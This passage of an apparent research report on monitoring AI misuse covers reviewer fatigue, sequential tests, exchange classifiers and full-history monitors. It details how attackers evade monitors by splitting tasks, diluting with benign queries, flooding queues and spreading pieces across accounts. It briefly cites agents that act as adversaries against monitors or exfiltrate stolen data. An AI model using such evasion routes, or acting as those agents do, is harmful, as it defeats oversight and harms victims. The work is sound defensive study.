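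Tired reviewers make the problem worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* simulates a reviewer who makes no mistakes in the first 50 cases and then becomes steadily less accurate. When the guard escalated every action, 39% of dangerous actions got through, compared with 22% when it escalated 72% of actions. Escalating fewer routine actions also delayed a flooding attack but did not stop it. The attack began to work after about 100 harmless actions and reached its maximum success rate by about 250.

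These results follow from an assumed fatigue curve, not from measurements of people. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, also simulated their reviewers, whose accuracy rises as they warm up and then falls. They trained a system that accounts for how many cases a person has already handled, and it outperformed methods that assume constant accuracy. They cite the case of a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in a day, when the typical load was 50.

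#### Two platforms that lost reviewers

During the pandemic, two platforms faced the same shortage without an attacker causing it. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) explains that the company chose to remove too much rather than too little. Removals more than doubled from one quarter to the next, and the share of appeals that succeeded rose from 25% to 50%. Fewer than 3% of removals were appealed, so these figures do not show how many of the other removals were mistakes. YouTube limited the damage by generally not issuing penalties for videos that no person had reviewed.

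Facebook also relied more on automation, but it reported acting on less suicide and self-injury content, an area where it depends heavily on people (Rosen, 2020, *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020*). The number of items fell from 1.7 million to 911,000 in a quarter, according to Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide* (2020). It had been 5 million in the last quarter of 2019, before the shutdowns, so other causes probably contributed. Action on hate speech rose from 9.6 million items to 22.5 million as automated detection improved.

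#### Limits, priorities and a stricter default

An operator can limit how many unjudged messages each account may add to the queue. With a limit of five a day, an attacker needs 4,000 accounts to add 20,000 cases in a day. A typical user who sends 20 messages a day would cause an abstention less than once every two days, so the limit would rarely affect them. It would affect people much more if they write in a language or technical vocabulary that the classifier handles badly.

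Reviewers can also take the most dangerous cases first. Meta ranks content by severity, by how fast it is spreading and by how likely it is to break the rules. Gocmen, Lykouris and colleagues (2025), in *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs*, improve on such rankings with the score

*chance of violation × (recent views + predicted future views, up to a cap)*

The cap keeps reviewers from spending time on a post just because it might become very popular, since they can still remove it once its popularity is clearer. In simulations with real view histories from YouTube and invented violation probabilities, this ranking prevented as much harm as existing rankings while using 11% to 20% fewer reviewer hours. An AI system's answer can cause harm as soon as someone reads it, so the idea fits suspicious accounts better than single messages.

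Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, change which cases enter the review queue. Fixed thresholds send reviewers too many cases at busy times. Their rule admits a post only if the expected loss from leaving it to the classifier exceeds the delay it would cause, estimated from the number of similar posts already waiting. When many similar posts arrive at once, posts of that kind soon stop entering the queue, while other kinds still reach a reviewer. But the classifier alone then decides the posts kept out of the queue, so an attacker could flood it with harmless messages that resemble a harmful one to keep the harmful one from reaching a reviewer.

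The operator therefore also needs a stricter default for cases no reviewer can reach. With the costs used here, that means blocking whenever the chance of harm exceeds about 1%. Applying this rule to everyone would let an attacker disrupt the service for other users. The operator can reduce that risk by applying the rule first to the accounts that produce the most unjudged messages.

### Random checks on unjudged inputs

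An operator who cannot review every unjudged input can check a random share. If each one has a 5% chance of a check, the chance that someone reads at least one of *n* pieces is

*1 − 0.95<sup>n</sup>*

| Pieces sent | Chance that at least one is read |
|---|---|
| 5 | 23% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 50 | 92% |

Splitting a task into more pieces helps an attacker against a classifier that judges each piece separately, but it also raises the chance that a reviewer who checks a sample of messages will see one of the pieces. Checking 5% of 20,000 messages a day takes 1,000 reviews, which is work for two and a half reviewers.

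A reviewer who reads one piece of an attack may not recognise the attack. In tests by Kothamasu and colleagues, people who saw isolated pieces mostly agreed with the guards that the pieces were benign. If a reviewer recognises only 3% of isolated pieces as part of a harmful task, the chance of catching someone who sends 20 pieces falls from 64% to 3%. If the reviewer also sees the surrounding history and recognises 80%, the chance is 56%. Reading the history takes longer, and at five minutes per check, 1,000 checks a day need about ten reviewers.

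Random checks also let the operator estimate how much harm goes unnoticed. *Measuring Prevalence of Violating Content on Facebook* (Facebook, 2019) notes that people sometimes see harmful content mainly because nobody detected or reported it. If 3 of 1,000 randomly checked messages are harmful, the best estimate for all 20,000 is 60, with a 95% interval from about 12 to 175. The operator should also check some of the inputs that the classifier judged safe, since many pieces of a split task will be among them.

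Privacy terms sometimes forbid people to read inputs. For such cases, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026), in *CorrectGuard*, used a second model to estimate whether a guard's verdict was right. They trained or prompted it with examples from twelve public datasets and tested it on a thirteenth, rotating through all thirteen. Qwen3Guard was right 68% of the time on average. The best second model judged the guard's verdicts correctly 79% of the time, but on only 6 of the 13 datasets did it do better than assuming the guard is always right. When the second model saw only a scrambled numerical representation of the text, the gain was at most about three points. These estimates can help an operator choose what to escalate, but they are too uneven to replace random human checks where law and contract allow them.

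### Delayed review in batches

Some systems release the output first and check it afterwards. Microsoft announced a filter for its Azure OpenAI Service that runs while the user is receiving text, and warned customers that this is faster but can be less safe. A review at the end of each day delays the check further, but lets the reviewer compare many inputs at once.

Suppose four unjudged messages a day normally concern a rare technical procedure, and one day there are 40. Each may look harmless, but the cluster gives a reviewer a reason to investigate. If the operator tracks 5,000 such topics and investigates any with 15 or more messages in a day, chance alone would produce a false cluster about once every ten days, assuming the messages are independent. News events and school assignments will produce more false clusters. A single attacker who splits a task into seven pieces would raise the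 count only to about 11, which is below the threshold, so this check mainly finds large campaigns.

Delayed review also allows a more careful assessment. Anthropic used a model to grade coding sessions that its safety systems had flagged, scoring the severity of any harm and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Fully reversible changes scored 0 for severity, and deleting rows from a production database scored 7. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their work may explain part of the gap.

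When the classifier abstains, operators can allow actions that are easy to undo and review them later, but they need to hold irreversible ones until someone or something has judged them. After a delayed review, an operator can still suspend an account, cancel stolen credentials, restore an edited file or warn a victim, but can't take back an answer the attacker has read or recover data that has already spread. A nightly review may interrupt a task that takes a week, but it comes too late to stop one that takes twenty minutes.

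## Judging the pieces of one conversation together

When a classifier abstains because a message contains too little evidence, the missing evidence may arrive a few messages later. A monitor can keep the message and judge it again together with later messages, instead of applying a default action and discarding it. A monitor that uses evidence from earlier inputs to judge later ones is called stateful.

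The system still has to handle the current message while the monitor waits. If it answers, an attacker gets that answer, but the monitor still uses the message as evidence when it judges the rest of the conversation.

### Wald's sequential test

The sequential probability ratio test is the classical rule for deciding when to stop collecting evidence. The statistician Abraham Wald published it in 1945 for quality control in manufacturing. After each observation, the tester accepts one of two hypotheses or waits for more data.

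For a monitor, let *p<sub>1</sub>(x)* be the probability of message *x* from a user who is splitting a harmful task, and *p<sub>0</sub>(x)* its probability from a benign user. After *n* messages the running sum is

*S<sub>n</sub> = log(p<sub>1</sub>(x<sub>1</sub>) / p<sub>0</sub>(x<sub>1</sub>)) + … + log(p<sub>1</sub>(x<sub>n</sub>) / p<sub>0</sub>(x<sub>n</sub>))*

The monitor compares this sum with two boundaries:

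- If *S<sub>n</sub>* is at least *b*, it flags the conversation.
- If *S<sub>n</sub>* is at most *−a*, it clears the conversation.
- Otherwise it waits for the next message.

For a false-alarm rate *α* and a miss rate *β*, Wald's approximate boundaries are *b = log((1 − β)/α)* and *a = log((1 − α)/β)*. The space between them is like the abstention band in Chow's rule, but each new message can move the sum out of it.

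Suppose 80% of an attacker's messages have some feature, such as a technical subject, and 40% of benign messages do. A message with the feature adds log 2, or 0.69, to the running score, and one without it subtracts log 3, or 1.10. For a false-alarm rate of 1% and a miss rate of 5%, the boundaries are about 4.55 and −2.99. The test therefore flags a conversation that starts with seven messages in a row with the feature and clears one that starts with three in a row without it.

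On average, this test needs about 13 messages when the user is an attacker and eight or nine when the user is benign. A test that used a fixed number of messages would need 24 for the same error rates. According to *Change, dependence, and discovery* (2025), a review of the statistician T. L. Lai's work, Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average, whichever hypothesis is true.

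Even the fastest possible test may be too slow for a split task. The median task in the benchmark of Pramod and colleagues has seven pieces. The chance that an attacker's first seven messages all have the feature is 21%. In the other 79% of cases, the attacker would finish a seven-piece task before the test could raise a flag. A conversation that ends between the boundaries gets no verdict, so the operator still needs a default action.

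A flag from this test is also far from proof. At the upper boundary, the messages are about 95 times as probable from an attacker as from a benign user. If one user in 1,000 is an attacker, the probability of harm is then about 9%, which justifies a review but perhaps not a block. The probability would reach 80% only after 12 messages in a row with the feature.

### Assumptions that an attacker can break

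*Private Sequential Hypothesis Testing for Statisticians* (2022) explains that Wald's test is optimal when the tester knows both distributions completely and the observations are independent draws from one of them. An attacker who chooses what to send can violate both conditions.

In the example, the attacker can evade the monitor just by showing the feature less often. If it appears in fewer than about 61% of their messages, the sum falls on average and the monitor tends to clear them, even though the feature appears in only 40% of benign users' messages. The operator could assume a lower rate for attackers, but each message would then provide much less evidence. Telling a 50% rate from a 40% rate takes about 200 messages on average.

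*Sequential Adversarial Hypothesis Testing* (2025) studies an attacker who sees the past observations and picks the distribution of each new one from a known set. The error rates of a modified version of Wald's test still fall exponentially as observations accumulate. How fast they fall depends on how close the attacker's set is to the benign one. If the attacker can imitate benign messages exactly, the two sets overlap and the guarantee no longer holds.

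Messages in a conversation also depend on one another. *Change, dependence, and discovery* reports that Lai extended Wald's result to dependent observations in 1981, but only as the permitted error rates approach zero and if the average evidence per observation converges quickly enough to a constant. A task of seven pieces is too short for the result to help, and an attacker has no reason to supply evidence at a steady rate.

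*E-valuator* (2025) drops the assumption of independence. It tests the whole sequence of scores that a checking model has given an agent's steps so far, and sets the threshold to control false alarms. A monitor can use this kind of test on a conversation. Let *M* be the probability of the whole sequence if it came from an attacker, divided by its probability if it came from a benign user. In a benign conversation, the chance that *M* ever exceeds 1/*α* is at most *α*, however often the monitor checks. This limits false alarms as long as the operator's model of benign traffic is accurate, but it does not guarantee that the monitor will catch an attacker whose behaviour differs from past attacks.

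#### Harmless messages before and between the pieces

Wald's lower boundary creates a further weakness, because the monitor stops collecting evidence once it has cleared a conversation. *SafeDream* (2026), a system for detecting jailbreaks that develop over several turns, instead uses a running sum that cannot fall below zero:

*G<sub>t</sub> = max(0, G<sub>t−1</sub> + Λ<sub>t</sub> − κ)*

Here *Λ<sub>t</sub>* is the log-odds of harm from the risk score for turn *t*, and *κ* is the average log-odds in benign conversations. SafeDream raises an alarm when *G* reaches a threshold. If *G* is just below the threshold, it runs an additional check, which amounts to escalating on partial evidence.

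The table applies both rules to the earlier example, with the same steps and the same upper boundary of 4.55.

| Messages in the conversation | Wald's test | Sum with a floor at zero |
|---|---|---|
| Seven pieces with the feature | Flags at the seventh piece | Flags at the seventh piece |
| Three harmless messages without it, then the seven pieces | Clears the conversation before the first piece | Flags at the seventh piece |
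| The seven pieces, each followed by a harmless message without it | Reaches no verdict | Never flags |

The floor stops an attacker from sending harmless messages in advance to offset later evidence, but harmless messages between the pieces still cancel evidence. The floored sum also never clears a conversation as harmless, so the chance of a false alarm grows with the length of the conversation. Operators should therefore measure false alarms per thousand messages as well as per conversation.

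Both rules add up scores that a classifier gave to separate messages. If two pieces are harmless alone but dangerous together, neither raises the sum. A language model that reads the whole conversation can detect the combination.

### Exchange classifiers

The smallest useful unit to judge is a request together with its answer, because an answer can look harmless by itself and still be harmful given what the user asked. Anthropic's earlier safeguard used separate classifiers for requests and answers, and the answer classifier did not have access to the request.

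Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with a single exchange classifier. It first reads the request alone, then reads each new batch of the model's answer, as it is written, together with the request and the earlier conversation. The system can stop the answer partway through. The software stores the computation for text the classifier has already read, so the classifier does not start over with each batch. It can therefore reassess an unclear request each time the answer adds information.

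In the red-team tests described earlier, the exchange classifier had about half as many high-risk vulnerabilities per query as the separate classifiers, but used about 50% more computation. Four of the 13 attacks on the separate classifiers worked on all eight test questions, and testers took an average of 27 hours to find them. One of the two attacks on the exchange classifier worked on all eight questions, and it took 100 hours to find.

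These counts are small. If both systems were equally robust, chance alone would give the exchange classifier two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities about a quarter of the time. The exchange classifier also judged answers with a larger model than the earlier system did, so some of any improvement may come from model size rather than the added context. The two systems protected different Claude models too, though Cunningham and colleagues expect this to matter little. However, they reused their ordinary request classifier without training it specifically for exchanges, so such training might improve the design further.

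When an attacker splits a harmful task into several requests, an exchange classifier helps once the conversation so far reveals the aim. For many of these requests, the answer is as harmless as the request itself, so testing a monitor on them requires whole conversations.

### What the full history adds

Pramod and colleagues published a benchmark for this purpose in October 2026. It has about 6,200 AI agent transcripts, covering split tasks and prompt injections. They tested 17 monitor configurations and let each one flag at most 10% of benign conversations.

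The split tasks use 582 harmful and 583 benign sequences of user requests from an earlier dataset. Gemma 4, an open model from Google, wrote the agent's side of each conversation, including invented results from tools such as e-mail and web search. A harder set mixes benign requests into the harmful sequences. The table gives combined results for both sets, with the same Gemma model as the monitor.

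| What the monitor reads | What it rates | AUC | Recall | First flag inside the harm window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent message | The agent's action | 0.904 | 0.784 | 33% |
| The full history | The aim of the tasks together | 0.960 | 0.956 | 17% |
| The full history | The agent's current action | 0.952 | 0.943 | 43% |
| Quotations from the history | The agent's conduct | 0.953 | 0.932 | 50% |

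The last design, extract-and-evaluate, comes from Arike and colleagues (2026), in *How does information access affect LLM monitors' ability to detect sabotage?* One call to a language model extracts at least five suspicious quotations from the history. A second call receives only the user's first message and those quotations, and returns the score.

Reading the history cut the share of harmful conversations missed from 21.6% to 4.4%. It also raised AUC by 0.033 to 0.089 on all nine models that ran both versions, so the result does not depend on one monitor model. Even a 2-billion-parameter model had an AUC of 0.94 with the full history, which suggests that operators can use cheap models for this work.

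The benign requests in the harder set lowered recall by only one to five percentage points and changed AUC by at most 0.012. A model that reads the text can evidently recognise related pieces even when unrelated requests separate them, whereas a simple running sum would lose the evidence. But the benchmark inserted the benign requests at random, and an attacker could choose them more carefully.

A false-positive budget of 10% is very generous. If one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, a monitor with this false-positive rate and 95.6% recall raises more than 100 false alarms for each attack it catches. At a budget of 2%, the three main monitors had a usable threshold in only one of six tests across the two kinds of attack, because they gave many benign conversations very high scores. Services could use such a monitor to select conversations for a second classifier, but few could let it block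 conversations by itself.

### Whether the flag comes in time

A flag anywhere in the conversation counts toward recall, even if it comes after the damage. Pramod and colleagues therefore defined a harm window, which opens at the first agent message that commits to a harmful action and closes at the action that completes the overall aim. In one 72-message transcript, the agent drafts a deceptive e-mail early on, but the window opens at message 25, when the agent commits to sending it. The agent then uses the passwords it receives, and the window closes at message 68, when it sends stolen data to the attacker. The median window is ten messages long in the split tasks and two in prompt injections.

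The monitor with the highest recall placed its first flag inside this window in only 17% of harmful conversations. Most of its mistimed flags came early. It rates user messages as well as the agent's, and often flagged the user's request just before the agent agreed to it. When Pramod and colleagues counted only its scores on agent messages, the share rose to 41%, close to the 43% for the monitor that rates the agent's action. Much of the difference between those two monitors therefore comes from where the benchmark starts the window.

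Early flags were also often justified. Of 21 that Pramod and colleagues inspected, 18 fell on preparation, such as drafting a deceptive message or looking for someone's credentials, two fell on steps that were already harmful, and one had no apparent justification. An operator who mainly wants to prevent harm may prefer an early flag to one that comes a few messages later.

A reviewer who responds to an early flag may see only preparation and reasonably clear the conversation. If the monitor then stops checking it, the flag has helped the attacker. The monitor should keep judging the conversation after the review and raise a new flag when the evidence grows. The benchmark scores only the first flag, so it does not measure how well this would work. StepShield, another benchmark from 2026, also scores monitors on when they detect harm, according to *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence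 for Agent Security* (2026).

#### Thresholds fixed in advance

The timing results in the table use whichever threshold gave the best timing on the test data within the 10% budget. An operator has to choose a threshold beforehand, so Pramod and colleagues repeated the test with thresholds set on a separate tenth of the benign conversations.

| Monitor | Inside the window | Too early | Too late | Never flagged |
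|---|---|---|---|---|
| One message, action | 33% | 44% | 1% | 22% |
| Full history, aim of the tasks | 4% | 89% | 1% | 6% |
| Full history, current action | 21% | 74% | 1% | 4% |
| Extract-and-evaluate | 38% | 52% | 2% | 8% |

Fixing the threshold in advance lowered the share inside the window by about 0.12 on average over 500 random choices of the separate tenth, and left recall almost unchanged. The single-message monitor then had a larger share inside the window than the action-rating monitor with the full history (33% against 26%). The full history's advantage in timing therefore depends on a well-chosen threshold, but its advantage in recall does not.

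A stricter threshold can improve timing because it delays the first flag until there is more evidence. To find that threshold, an operator needs past attacks labeled with when the harm began, as well as benign traffic.

Rating the action also works far better on prompt injections and lowers AUC on split tasks by only 0.008. An operator who can run only one of the two full-history monitors should therefore choose the one that rates the action.

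### Conversations in which the model refused

An agent may recognise the harmful aim partway through a conversation and refuse to continue. To test how monitors handle this, Pramod and colleagues made 1,644 transcripts that copy a harmful conversation up to some point and end with a refusal. When the agent refused the first harmful step, monitors that rate its actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these conversations on most models. The full-history monitor that rates the aim flagged 82% to 99% on nine models.

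The two groups raised these flags for different reasons. The action-rating monitors had flagged earlier preparation and almost never flagged the refusal. The aim-rating monitor usually scored the refusal at least 8 out of 10, probably because a refusal to help with fraud is evidence that someone asked for that help.

The benchmark counts these flags as false positives because the agent did no harm. But the user asked for something harmful and may try again, so an operator looking for attackers could want the record. Checking these flags takes reviewers' time, so an operator can log refused conversations separately and prioritize those in which the agent complied.

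### The cost of rereading

A monitor that rereads the whole history after every message does far more reading than one that reads each message once. For *n* messages of equal length, it reads

*1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2*

messages instead of *n*. The ratio is *(n + 1)/2*, so a 30-message conversation takes about 15 times as much reading and a 500-message one about 250 times as much. Stored computation can reduce the cost, as it does for the exchange classifier, and an operator can also run the monitor only before consequential actions.

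Asking the monitor to reason step by step also uses far more output tokens, with uncertain benefit. On one of the two main models in the benchmark, it used 49 to 80 times as many and raised AUC by 0.013 to 0.036. On the other, it used 38 to 113 times as many and lowered AUC by up to 0.024.

### Synthetic conversations and fixed attacks

Because one model wrote every agent message and tool result, the transcripts may contain clues that real conversations lack. One likely source is that the model had seen the attacker's aim, so Pramod and colleagues rewrote 50 harmful conversations without showing the model that aim. The full-history monitor's AUC after eight messages hardly changed, from 0.885 to 0.881. The timing labels are less certain, since language models assigned them too. Two different models chose exactly the same starting message in 27 of 40 conversations.

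The benchmark's attacks are also fixed, so it does not test an attacker who adapts to the monitor. In a small trial, Pramod and colleagues let a language model reword the text around the agent's actions after each detection, but not the actions themselves. At most 2 of 40 split tasks escaped detection this way. An attacker who can choose different actions has much more freedom. In SLEIGHT-Bench, a separate test in which the agent itself is the adversary, a monitor based on Claude Opus 4.6 did not catch 20 of the 40 attacks in any of ten trials at a 1% false-positive rate.

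### Very long histories

The agent and tool text in the benchmark's split tasks averages less than 2,000 tokens per conversation. Real coding sessions often exceed 500,000 tokens, and monitors become less reliable at that length. In *Classifier Context Rot*, Martin and Roger (2026) placed 800,000 tokens of ordinary coding work before transcripts in which an agent took a subtly dangerous action. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 missed the action 2 to 30 times as often as when they read the original transcript alone.

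Detection was worst when the harmful action was in the middle. With 500,000 tokens of harmless work before the transcript and 100,000 after it, a monitor that did not reason before answering caught 5% of the attacks. Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning did much better. Stronger models have appeared since the test, so the exact rates may be out of date, but an operator cannot assume that a monitor that does well on short conversations will also do well on long ones.

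Martin and Roger also tested some fixes. Running the monitor more often helped because it saw the dangerous action while the action was still recent. Reminders after each tool call helped with obvious attacks but not with subtle ones that had 300,000 tokens on each side. Training a model on transcripts with inserted attacks improved its detection of very similar attacks but did not significantly improve its detection of the subtler ones. Each of these attacks occupied a short stretch of the transcript, and Martin and Roger expect attacks spread over the whole history to be even harder to detect.

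A long history can also lead a monitor to give benign work a high suspicion score. In *Paranoid Monitors*, Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) lengthened transcripts of a simulated bank-transfer task and found that, beyond 30,000 tokens, standard monitors scored benign transcripts as more suspicious than malicious ones. No threshold can then give good results, because raising it loses detected attacks faster than it removes false alarms.

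Several newer designs therefore store a summary of the evidence. *Paranoid Monitors* proposes a two-stage monitor that keeps a ledger. *TRACE* (2026) trains one component to compress the safety evidence in a history and another to judge from both the compressed evidence and the full text. Extract-and-evaluate uses quotations in a similar way. In a design that passes on only the summary, the component that selects the evidence acts as a first-stage filter. If it leaves out a harmless-looking piece whose importance becomes clear 100 messages later, the judge never sees it, so the operator needs to keep the original text and let the monitor search it again.

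## Linking pieces across sessions and accounts

A monitor that reads one conversation at a time carries no evidence over to the next. In the earlier example of weak evidence, two pieces judged together were enough for a review, but the monitor would allow every piece if each arrived in its own conversation. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave the example of someone asking about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access or what security tools can detect in another.

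Spreading a task over sessions can also remove warning signs. *Magnet* compares harmful tasks sent in one message, over several messages, and to separate agents that each receive one piece. Among failed attempts, the share due to refusals fell from the first setup to the third, while the share due to lost context rose. Operators can treat a refusal as a sign that someone may have tried something harmful, but they get no such sign when an agent loses track of the task.

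To join the pieces, a provider needs a way to recognise each user, a stored history and a rule for which parts of that history the monitor reads.

### Choosing what to keep from a user's history

Brown and colleagues tested two such rules, assuming that the provider can trace all of a person's queries to one account.

A rolling window contains the user's most recent queries. Brown and colleagues limited the monitor's window to 30 queries, which at about 1,000 tokens each nearly fill a 32,000-token context. The window worked well when a large share of the queries were harmful, but it failed when benign queries pushed the harmful ones out. For example, if a task has seven pieces and one query in four is a piece, all seven fit in the window. At one in ten, the window holds about three, and at one in a hundred it usually holds none. Current models can read much longer histories, but they miss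 more in them, as the tests with 800,000 tokens of coding work showed.

The alternative is a buffer of the user's most suspicious queries, however old they are:

1. A version of Llama-Guard-3-8B, trained on examples of the attack, scores each query by itself.
2. The system keeps the 30 queries with the highest scores, or the whole history if it has fewer than 30.
3. A second model reads these queries together, from most to least suspicious, and labels the user harmful or benign.
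4. If the label is "harmful", the service denies the user's later requests.

The tests used histories of 10 to 400 queries. The buffer raised AUC from 0.76 to 0.79 with the fine-tuned Llama-Guard-3-8B as the second model, and from 0.71 to 0.86 with Llama-3-70B, a larger general-purpose model. The larger model was worse at classifying single queries but evidently better at identifying how they fit together. The size of the gain is uncertain because the starting figures appear to measure how well each model ranks single queries, while the later ones measure how well it ranks users.

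The buffer also takes less compute than a rolling window. The window changes with every query, but a new benign query enters a full buffer only if it outscores one of the 30 already there. If scores arrive in random order, the chance of this falls to about 7.5% by the 400th query. Over those 400 queries, the second model has to read a changed buffer about 107 times, compared with 400 for the window.

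#### Dilution with benign queries

Brown and colleagues found that an attacker who mixes in enough benign queries can still significantly increase false alarms for every classifier they tried. To keep catching attackers whose histories look mostly innocent, the operator has to lower the threshold, which also flags more innocent users. The table shows the share of flags that were correct when the threshold was low enough to catch 90% of the harmful cases.

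| Share of queries that are harmful | Judging single queries | Judging the buffer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 15.6% | 18.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 1.5% | 13.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.3% | 13.9% |
| 1 in 4,000 | 0.0% | 17.4% |

More than four in five of the buffer's flags were wrong at every level of dilution. Its apparently stable precision is weak evidence that it withstands dilution. If only one query in 4,000 is harmful, fewer than a tenth of attackers with 400 queries have sent a harmful one. A monitor could then catch 90% of attackers only by flagging almost nine in ten benign users. The columns also seem to use different units, queries on the left and users on the right, which would exaggerate the buffer's advantage.

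### Pieces that never enter the buffer

The buffer reintroduces the abstention problem at the user level, because the second model judges only the 30 queries with the highest scores. Brown and colleagues assume that harmful queries score higher on average than most benign ones, but an attacker splits a task so that each piece scores low. If the first classifier skips a message because it is too short, and the software stores the missing score as zero, the message goes to the bottom of the ranking. The abstention then lets the piece through and also removes it from the evidence against later pieces.

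How much the buffer loses depends on how well the first classifier ranks single pieces. The table gives the average number of pieces from a seven-piece task that rank among the top 30 queries. These averages hold if scores are normally distributed with the same spread for pieces and benign queries.

| AUC on single pieces | History of 100 queries | 400 queries | 4,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.76 | 4.8 | 2.3 | 0.5 |
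| 0.60 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| 0.50 | 2.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |

Brown and colleagues got an AUC of 0.76 after training on the exact attack, while the released guard achieved 0.60. At 0.50, the buffer is a random sample and holds as many pieces as a rolling window would if the attacker spread them evenly over the history.

The same selection makes innocent heavy users look worse than innocent light users. Under these assumptions, the 30 highest scores from 100 benign queries average 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, while the 30 highest from 400 average 1.9. The second model receives only those 30 and may treat them as typical of the user. Giving it the user's total number of queries could help, though Brown and colleagues did not test this.

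### Other rules for what to keep

An operator can choose the evidence in other ways, some of which researchers have tested.

| Rule | What it could recover | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Store queries without a verdict separately | Pieces on which the classifier abstained | None known |
| Keep a random sample of low-scoring queries | Some pieces that the classifier cleared | None known |
| Retrieve earlier queries that seem to share an aim | Cleared pieces related to the current one | Liao and colleagues |
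| Group similar queries from all accounts | Pieces sent from different accounts | Sun and colleagues |
| Record which functions each user has obtained | Pieces of tasks on a known list | Sun and colleagues |

Storing unjudged queries separately would take little space. If the classifier abstains on 2% of messages, a history of 400 contains about eight unjudged ones. But this would miss pieces that the classifier wrongly clears, which seem to be the larger problem. A random sample can include those too, but it must contain 229 of the 400 queries to capture four of seven pieces on average. Small samples are better suited to the random human checks described earlier.

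Retrieval is more promising because it doesn't require the provider to decide in advance which queries matter. When a new query arrives, the system searches the stored history for related ones and gives them all to a guard. Ordinary search tools look for similar subjects, but the pieces of a task may have different subjects. Liao and colleagues give the harmless example of a robotics project, which might involve questions about battery chemistry, motor torque and sensor calibration. They trained a small retriever to place queries with the same hidden aim close together, even if their wording and topic differ. It beat much larger general-purpose models at finding related queries for aims it had not seen in training. It also gave the highest recall on harmful tasks among the trained retrievers, with every guard tested.

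Retrieval lets a system use a piece that scored near zero as evidence months later, if the system has kept it. The provider therefore has to store far more than 30 queries per user.

### When the pieces come from several accounts

Tracking each account's history is of little use against an attacker with ten accounts. Sun and colleagues show why better classification cannot solve this. Suppose three accounts each request one part of a harmful program. They may belong to one person who will combine the answers, or to three strangers. If the requests, timing and account details are identical in both cases, every monitor will make the same decisions. Reading the model's answers doesn't help either, because they follow from the requests and carry no information about who will combine them.

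Sun and colleagues then work out the best that any monitor could do. Their ideal monitor knows exactly which function each request asks for and sees the full history of the service. If the attacker gets one attempt per piece and the account details give nothing away, the lowest achievable success rate for attacks is

*1 − B/D*

Here *B* is the number of benign requests that the monitor may block, and *D* is the number it would have to block to stop every task. The benchmark has 11,393 benign requests for the same functions as the attack pieces, and *D* is 1,998, or 17.5% of them. If the monitor may block only 1% of them, *B* is about 114, and attacks would still succeed at least 94% of the time.

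Account details can change this result. If benign users request a function repeatedly from accounts that the service recognises, while the attack comes from new accounts, the ideal monitor can stop every attack by blocking the new accounts, which blocks only 0.8% of the matched benign requests. But this works only if the attacker gets one attempt. With two attempts, attacks succeed at least 37% of the time, and with sixteen, at least 92%. Limiting retries is therefore as important as limiting new accounts.

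Existing monitors do much worse than the ideal one. Sun and colleagues adapted eight designs, including Granite Guardian, to their benchmark and held all of them to the limits on false blocks described earlier. The best design within those limits, which judged each request together with a running summary of earlier ones, still let 97.6% of attacks succeed in the main test. A monitor that grouped similar requests across accounts and sent suspicious groups to a language model blocked almost nothing at its chosen threshold.

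They also gave one monitor a complete and accurate record of which functions it had released. With a single record for the whole service, the monitor stopped every attack but blocked 22% of the matched benign requests. With a separate record for each account, it blocked no benign requests, but every attacker who used new accounts succeeded.

Keeping one record for everybody produces so many false alarms because innocent users' separate requests can add up to a complete set. Suppose a task has seven pieces, and in a given month 1% of innocent users independently ask for each piece. The table gives the chance that a group of innocent users, wrongly treated as one person, appears to have collected all seven.

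| Users merged into one record | Chance that the record contains all seven pieces |
|---|---|
| 10 | Less than one in ten million |
| 100 | 4% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% |

Linking a handful of accounts by a shared payment card is thus fairly safe, while linking everyone behind a university's network address is not.

Sun and colleagues constructed the account patterns themselves, so their figures describe possible conditions rather than any real service.

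A provider can hinder attackers who spread pieces across accounts by making accounts harder to replace. Brown and colleagues point out that an attacker who keeps opening accounts has to pass payment or identity checks each time, and that the switching may look unusual. Identity checks also exclude some honest people, including those who lack the right documents or have good reason to remain anonymous.

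### What one provider cannot see

An attacker can send pieces of a task to different providers. A provider that receives three of seven pieces cannot recover the other four, however long it keeps its records. A model that runs on the attacker's own computer leaves no record with any provider, so an attacker who uses one to split the task and combine the answers also hides the aim and the result.

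Companies share some of what they learn in threat reports. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, says Anthropic's September 2026 report describes an operation against roughly 50 organisations. In that operation, an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. A report like this can help another provider recognise the method, but it comes too late to link the pieces of an attack in progress.

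#### Restricting who can get a piece

A provider that can't tell who will combine its answers can limit who receives the most sensitive ones. Anthropic offers some models, such as Claude Mythos 5, only to approved partners. The later Mythos 5.1 went to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). OpenAI reserves the most sensitive cybersecurity and biology capabilities of GPT-5.6 for trusted defenders.

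Verified access can stop a split task without linking its pieces, because the attacker usually needs all of them. The provider has to restrict only one piece to verified users, ideally the one the fewest innocent users want. In Sun and colleagues' benchmark, blocking one function per task for everybody would deny 17.5% of the matched benign requests. If four-fifths of those requests came from verified users, the share denied would fall to 3.5%.

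This protection fails if the attacker can get the restricted piece from another provider or a local model, or can take over a verified account. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* notes that some recent misuse involved credentials stolen from business customers, which are hard to detect without watching for abnormal traffic. Providers therefore still have to monitor verified users.

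### Customers who contract for no data retention

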